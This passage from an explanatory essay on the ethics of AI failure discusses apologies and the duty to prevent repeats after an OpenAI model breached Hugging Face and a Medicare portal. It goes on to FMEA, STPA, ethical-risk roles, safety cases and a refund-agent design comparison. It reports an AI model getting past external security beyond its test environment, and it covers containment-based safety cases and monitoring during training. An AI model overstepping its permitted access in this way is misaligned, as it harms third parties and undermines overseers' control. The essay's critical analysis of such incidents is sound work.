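How much an apology means also depends on who makes it. Kwon flew to Sydney and could announce changes on the company's behalf, including immediate notice of any future breach. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, declined to appear. A promise from a senior manager who can carry it out is worth more than a chief executive's regrets, though Australians could reasonably have wanted to hear from Altman.

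Fear of lawsuits can keep a company silent. Under a 2006 law in England and Wales, an apology isn't in itself an admission of negligence, so a hospital can apologize on the day of an accident, before anyone knows the cause. The same rule would help developers, as long as it protects only the apology and doesn't let them hide the facts.

### Preventing a repeat

Once a system has failed, its developer can foresee another failure of the same kind, even if it could not have foreseen the first. The developer therefore has a duty to prevent a repeat, whether or not it was at fault the first time, and it is at fault if it neglects that duty.

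By that standard, the breach of Hugging Face was not a complete surprise. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*, an article on OpenAI's technical report, the behaviour behind the breach had emerged in the company's research environment more than two months earlier. The Medicare breach also came more than three weeks before Hugging Face detected its intruder. If OpenAI had noticed in June what it discovered in August, it could have tightened its tests before the larger incident. Searching quickly for past failures can therefore protect future victims as well as inform earlier ones.

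OpenAI says it has since imposed stricter controls on its test systems, and that these slow its research. Kwon added that the company would monitor models more closely during training and was reviewing its agents' tests back to November 2025. He also suggested that Australian organisations invest more in protecting their websites. This was good advice, and the government has asked for the data on the old Medicare portal to be moved to a better-protected site. But a company that has just got past someone's weak security is badly placed to recommend better security, and its own duty is no smaller if organisations ignore the advice.

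Governments can also put pressure on developers. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes plans for a regulator that could impose large penalties. Australia is also considering a crime of "failure to prevent", which would apply when a company's model does harm that the company didn't take reasonable steps to prevent. OpenAI seems unlikely to face charges. According to the HeadTopics summary, the federal police had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime.

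The proposed offence resembles the moral standard for missing safeguards, because both depend on what the company could reasonably have done. Courts would need to know which steps are reasonable, and past incidents are the best source for that. Yet the government has published only the recommendations of its review, and Albanese suggested it withheld the full report for national security reasons. The government could leave out the technical details of the weakness and still publish how OpenAI found the breach and why the warning took so long to get through. Other developers, and other agencies that leave inboxes unread, could use that information now.

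## How can a design for failure be judged morally?

A manager who must approve a design before release needs a way to judge the failures it might cause. Engineers have methods for scoring possible failures and tracing how they could arise, while ethicists have a method for working out what the people involved owe one another. None of these methods alone settles whether a design is good enough.

### Scoring failures

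*Failure mode and effects analysis*, or FMEA, is a long-established method that engineers have used for the space shuttle and for American nuclear power plants. As Rismani, Shelby and colleagues explain in *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (2022), a team lists everything a product has to do and the ways in which each function could go wrong. The team then scores each possible failure from 1 to 10 for severity (S), likelihood of occurrence (O) and difficulty of detection (D). The product of the three scores is the *risk priority number*:

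risk priority number = S × O × D

The team deals with the highest numbers first. Hospitals still use the method. In *Failure mode and effects analysis-guided digital redesign*, for example, a team used it to improve the handling of tissue samples during operations.

Suppose a hospital's prescribing assistant can fail in two ways. It may suggest a lethal dose, which is rare and which staff nearly always notice, so the team scores it 10 × 2 × 2 = 40. It may also suggest a drug that makes the patient sick for a day. That happens more often and is harder to spot, so it scores 4 × 4 × 4 = 64, and the team would work on it before the lethal doses.

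The scores are easier to judge when translated back into events. *A Case Study on Improving Intensive Care Unit (ICU) Services Reliability* defines an occurrence score of 2 as once in six years and a 4 as once in eight months, so a failure scored 4 happens nine times as often as one scored 2. A detection score of 2 means that staff catch 80–90% of the failures, and a 4 means 60–70%. If we take the middle of each range, the assistant would suggest a lethal dose about seven times in 40 years and the sickening drug 60 times. About 1 lethal dose and 21 doses of the sickening drug would reach a patient. Most people would rather prevent the one death, but the scores give the sickening drug higher priority.

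Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012), in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, explain the mathematical mistake. The scores are *ordinal*, which means they only give an order, like places in a race. A failure with a severity of 8 isn't necessarily twice as bad as one with a 4, so multiplying the scores has no clear meaning. For example, a mild failure scored 3 × 8 × 8 and a serious one scored 8 × 3 × 8 both come to 192. If each becomes one point more severe, the mild failure's total rises by 64 and the serious one's by only 24.

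A common fix is to treat every failure with the top severity score as urgent, whatever the product of its scores. *Use of failure mode and effects analysis for risk analysis* applies this rule to the handling of drugs in clinical trials. The rule would catch the lethal dose, but it would miss a failure that blinds someone if that failure was scored one point below the maximum. Whether a harm is permanent may also have very little effect on its score. On the intensive-care scale, very serious irreversible harm scores 8, and serious reversible harm scores 7.

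The number also doesn't show who is harmed. A failure that costs a clinic $500 and one that costs a patient $500 may get the same score, even though only the clinic chose the system. Rismani and colleagues interviewed 30 people who work on the social and ethical risks of AI at six companies. The participants stressed that an FMEA should record whom a failure affects. They also wanted guidance on how far to protect their company's interests versus those of users or society. These were first impressions, since each participant had heard the method explained for only about five minutes.

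Finally, a failure that nobody thinks of gets no score. Shebl and colleagues asked two hospital teams to analyse the use of two antibiotics, and compared the results with 22 incidents that staff had reported over three years. The teams had missed the type of failure behind nine of these incidents, including seven in which patients never received a dose, the most common failure in the reports. The researchers still think FMEA is useful for getting people from different professions to go through a process together, but they advise hospitals not to set priorities by the scores alone.

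### Looking for unsafe interactions

An accident can happen even when every part of a system does what its designers intended. In the clinic, the doctor entered her holiday correctly, and the messaging software delivered every offer to the right patient. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, developed *System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (STPA) to find dangers in the way that parts, people and organisations affect one another. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) summarises the steps, which would look like this for the clinic's agent:

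1. Define the losses to avoid and the hazards that could lead to them. A loss might be that a patient falls ill because she missed her treatment. The hazard is that she has no appointment and nobody at the clinic knows.
2. Draw the *control structure*, which shows who or what can change each part of the system and what information comes back. The manager sets the agent's permissions, the agent changes the calendar and the receptionist can correct it. At the weekend, no information reaches any of the staff.
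3. Look for unsafe control actions. The agent might cancel an appointment it should keep, fail to move a patient to another doctor, offer a slot too early, or go on cancelling for too long.
4. Work out how each unsafe action could come about. The agent might treat one doctor's absence as a closed clinic, or send its warning to an empty office.

The team can then write a requirement for each hazard, for example that the agent may not give away a patient's slot until she has another one. The team can write this rule without predicting the holiday error, so STPA suits systems whose individual mistakes can't be foreseen better than FMEA does.

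Dobbe (2022), in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, applies Leveson's ideas to AI. One of his cases is the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of fraud. Many fell deep into debt and had to sell their homes or cars. A risk classification system contributed. An analysis of the software alone might have treated a wrong classification as a small error, since it only marked a family for attention. Dobbe argues that the designers should have considered how such errors would affect a family's finances and health, which would have shown them the need for safeguards such as a proper way to contest the verdict.

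Some evidence suggests that STPA finds dangers that other analyses miss. Bloomfield and Rushby report that researchers applied it to a prescription-monitoring system and to face recognition in criminal justice, and found previously unrecognised hazards in both. These findings don't show how many accidents the method prevents.

STPA also leaves several moral decisions to the people who use it. They have to decide whose losses count and how much of the world to include in the analysis. A company that lists only its own losses will get an analysis of how to protect itself. Since the method doesn't estimate likelihood, a manager with money for one safeguard can't use it to decide which of two hazards to tackle. Rismani and colleagues add that neither STPA nor FMEA can determine whether a technology is good for society. Either method might make software that guesses people's gender slightly safer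 without addressing the objection to automating such guesses at all.

Dobbe warns that these methods also shape who has power over whom, because whoever draws the diagram decides who controls the system and whose information counts. He wants vulnerable people to take part. At the clinic, a patient who took part might have pointed out that she books time off work for each infusion, which no engineer would find in the calendar data.

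A full analysis takes a lot of work, so researchers have begun to give parts of it to language models. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) checks one such tool by running STPA on the tool itself. One hazard it found was that the tool might email a report before errors in it were resolved. A small developer may have no other affordable way to do the analysis, but a person should still choose which losses it should aim to prevent.

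### Working out who owes what to whom

Douglas and colleagues begin with relationships instead of failures. They define an *ethical risk* as the possibility that someone connected with an AI system will fail in a responsibility towards someone else. An assessor can apply their account in four steps:

1. Describe the whole system, including the software, the people and the rules they follow, and list everyone who affects it or is affected by it.
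2. For each risk, record who makes the decisions, who benefits and who is exposed to harm.
3. Use these roles to find out who depends on whom.
4. Derive the responsibilities that the decision-makers have towards the people who depend on them.

For the third step, Douglas and colleagues adapt a classification by the philosopher Jonathan Wolff.

| Relationship | Who has which role | Example |
|---|---|---|
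| Paternalist | One party decides, and another benefits and is exposed | A robotaxi developer and its passengers |
| Guarantor | One party decides and is exposed, and another benefits | Microsoft, which promised to pay the legal costs of some customers if material they made with its AI tools infringes copyright |
| Negative externality | One party decides and benefits, and another is exposed | The developer of an AI that designs surgical tools, and the technician who has to print a flawed design |
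| Adjudicatory | One party decides, a second benefits and a third is exposed | A regulator that decides whether a company may offer a risky product near people's homes |

People who face the same danger can have different roles. A robotaxi might injure its passenger or a cyclist. The passenger chose to ride in it, and the developer has to answer to her for how it drives. The cyclist can't keep robotaxis off her street except by campaigning for a ban, and only traffic law limits the risks the developer can impose on her. Douglas and colleagues conclude that the developer dominates the cyclist but not the passenger.

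Whoever makes the decisions about a risk is responsible for it. Before any failure, the decision-maker must reduce the risk and tell people about it. If a robotaxi hits a pedestrian, the developer must explain why, but it is to blame only if it could reasonably have foreseen the circumstances and effective precautions existed that it didn't use or that didn't work. Douglas and colleagues leave the finding of blame to investigators, which is sensible because a developer is a poor judge of its own conduct.

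The method is good at revealing people whom a designer has overlooked, but it gives little guidance on how much protection they are owed. Douglas and colleagues offer no scores and no way to compare a small risk to many people with a large risk to a few. They say that their list of stakeholders is incomplete, and they set legal liability aside. The roles also don't show how to divide responsibility when several parties make decisions, as the four companies behind the PocketOS deletion did. An assessor could use the method to decide whose losses to include in an STPA, then use the STPA to find out how those losses might happen.

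### Safety cases

Someone also has to decide whether the finished design is safe enough. In industries such as nuclear power and railways, companies often have to present a *safety case*, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. Bloomfield and Rushby use the broader term *assurance case*. A short one for the clinic's agent might look like this:

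| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The agent will cause a patient to miss treatment in no more than 1 in 100,000 appointments | The three claims below, and an argument that they are enough |
| It can't cancel more than three appointments a day | Tests of the ordinary software that enforces the limit |
| A person learns of every cancellation within an hour | Records from a trial at five clinics |
| Staff can restore an appointment before anyone else takes the slot | A practice run with 20 cancelled appointments |

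This is better than a general assurance because a critic can challenge each step. She might ask who learns of a cancellation on a Saturday, and whether five clinics are enough to support a rate as low as 1 in 100,000.

Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish safety cases by how much they depend on trusting the AI itself. A developer can argue that careful training has made the model reliable, or that simpler software around the model will stop it when it goes wrong. Bloomfield and Rushby prefer the second argument because people can understand and test simple software thoroughly. That argument works well for a limit on cancellations, but not for a chatbot's medical advice, which no simple program can check.

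In September 2026, OpenAI called for safety cases to be made before frontier training runs (those that produce the most capable new models) continue. A model's behaviour is still changing during training, so such a case would have to rely mainly on how well the model's surroundings contain it.

The word "acceptably" contains a moral judgement that the evidence can't supply. ISO 26262, the international safety standard for electronic systems in cars, defines safety as the absence of unreasonable risk, with "valid societal moral concepts" determining which risks are unreasonable. In *Risk-based Decision-making Fallacies*, Johnsen, Dodig Crnkovic and colleagues point out that the standard doesn't explain these concepts, although the whole method depends on them, and would require companies to state each remaining risk, justify it and plan how to keep reducing it. Outsiders could then see which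 risks a company had accepted on their behalf, although this wouldn't settle whether those risks were acceptable.

A safety case can also give people false confidence. In 2006 a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. An official review by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave found in 2009 that the aircraft's safety case had missed serious dangers, partly because the people who prepared it assumed the aircraft was safe. A developer that has already announced a release date faces a similar temptation to assume its system is safe. An independent reviewer who earns nothing from the release and has the power to delay it would partly remedy this.

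### Seven questions for a design

The following set of questions is the author's own synthesis, though it overlaps with van de Poel's conditions for experiments. Van Gelder and colleagues also want designers to ask how they can control the effects if things go wrong.

1. *Who bears the harm?* A single score hides this, and the duties that Douglas and colleagues describe depend on it. The answer should be as specific as "patients with treatment on a Monday", since the word "users" can conceal the few people who would suffer most.
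2. *Did they agree to the risk?* People accept far more risk when they choose it themselves. Johnsen and colleagues mention professional boxing, whose risk of injury nobody would tolerate on public transport.
3. *Can the harm be reversed?* If not, a plan for recovery is little use. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that the techniques of recovery can still help there by giving early warning of trouble.
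4. *How soon will someone notice?* By Monday, the clinic's cancellations were already hard to undo. One of Leveson's design principles, as Dobbe reports it, is that a person should be able to see a reversible error before its consequences become unacceptable.
5. *Can people escape?* Bloomfield and Rushby note that mines need escape routes because they are inherently dangerous. ISO 26262 similarly takes into account whether a person can still avoid an accident once a car's electronics have failed. Users of an AI service need a safe exit too.
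6. *Do the safeguards share a weakness?* Three backups behind one password may all disappear at once.
7. *Has anyone rehearsed the recovery?* GitLab found out that several of its backups were useless only when it needed them. Rismani and colleagues note that teams can use the results of an STPA to train operators and write tests, so each way in which a loss could arise can also serve as the script for a rehearsal.

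The developer shouldn't turn the answers into scores and add them up, because that would repeat the mistake of FMEA. A quick rehearsal doesn't make up for a harm that nobody can reverse. If the answer to the third question is no, the developer needs better answers to the others and, above all, a lower chance of failure. The questions don't replace estimates of how likely a failure is or how much good the system does. The developer shouldn't answer them alone, since the people exposed to the harm are the best judges of whether they could escape it.

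### Two designs for a refund agent

A hypothetical online marketplace for second-hand musical instruments handles 100,000 refunds a year, averaging $1,500 each, and takes the money from the seller. It can choose between two designs for an agent that decides on refunds.

The fast design uses a very accurate model and pays the buyer immediately, by a transfer that nobody can reverse. It wrongly grants 1 refund in 10,000, so ten sellers a year each lose $1,500 to buyers who keep both the money and the guitar.

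The slow design uses a cheaper model that wrongly grants 1 refund in 20, or 5,000 a year. But it notifies the seller and holds the money for a day. If she objects, an employee reviews the decision. We assume for now that sellers catch every mistake in time. Each mistake costs the seller about $2 of effort, and the wait costs each buyer about 20 cents, roughly a day's interest on the money.

| Question | Fast design | Slow design |
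|---|---|---|
| Who bears the harm? | Ten sellers, who lose $1,500 each | 5,000 sellers, who lose $2 each, and 100,000 buyers, who lose 20 cents each |
| Did they agree? | Sellers accepted the marketplace's terms, which set no limit on their losses | They accepted the same terms, but can object to each refund |
| Can it be reversed? | No, once the buyer has the money | Yes, for one day |
| How soon will someone notice? | When the seller checks her balance, which is too late | When she reads the notice |
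| Can people escape? | A seller can leave, but only after her loss | She can object and reach a person |
| Do the safeguards share a weakness? | There is only one, the model's accuracy | The objection and the review both depend on the notice |
| Has anyone rehearsed the recovery? | There is nothing to rehearse except compensation | Staff can practise cancelling refunds |

A consequentialist who counts every dollar equally would choose the fast design. It costs people $15,000 a year in total, while the slow design costs them $30,000 ($10,000 in sellers' effort and $20,000 in buyers' waiting).

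Someone who judges the designs by people's rights would object to these totals because thousands of trivial savings cannot cancel out ten people's serious losses. Each of the ten sellers can complain that the marketplace let a stranger take $1,500 from her so that others could have their money a day sooner. No seller or buyer under the slow design has a complaint nearly as serious.

Public policy contains a similar disagreement. Johnsen and colleagues contrast *Vision Zero*, the road engineering principle that no benefit to society can justify a death or serious injury, with safety standards that allow a small number of both. In practice, no car could ever meet Vision Zero. The rights-based judge has a similar problem, because even the slow design will sometimes fail.

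How often sellers miss the notice could change her verdict. Suppose 1 seller in 100 misses it because they are travelling or it lands in their spam folder. Fifty sellers a year would then lose $1,500 each, five times as many as under the fast design. The slow design is better for sellers only if fewer than 1 in 500 of its mistakes get through. The marketplace should therefore test the notices on real sellers before relying on them, and it could keep holding the money until the seller has opened the notice.

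Uncertainty could change the consequentialist's verdict too. She relies on the marketplace's estimated error rate of 1 in 10,000, which may be wrong, for instance because swindlers learn which claims the model accepts. If the true rate were 1 in 200, the fast design would cost sellers $750,000 a year. Even a 2% chance of this would make the two designs about equally costly on average, as long as sellers catch the slow design's mistakes.

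Compensation would bring the two judges closer to agreement. The marketplace could repay the ten sellers at a cost of about 15 cents per refund, and the loss would then fall on the company that chose the design and profits from it. Many defenders of rights would accept the fast design on that condition, though a seller who can't pay her rent while she waits for the money has still suffered harm. Compensation works here because the loss is money, and it would be much less convincing if the agent approved medical treatment.

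The marketplace could also combine the accurate model with the one-day hold. Then, even if 1 seller in 100 missed her notice, only about one seller every ten years would lose $1,500. The rights-based judge would prefer this design to both others. The consequentialist would still choose the fast design, because waiting costs the buyers $20,000 a year and the hold saves the sellers only about $15,000. But she would agree to the hold if she thought a dollar matters at least a third more to someone losing $1,500 than to someone losing 20 cents.
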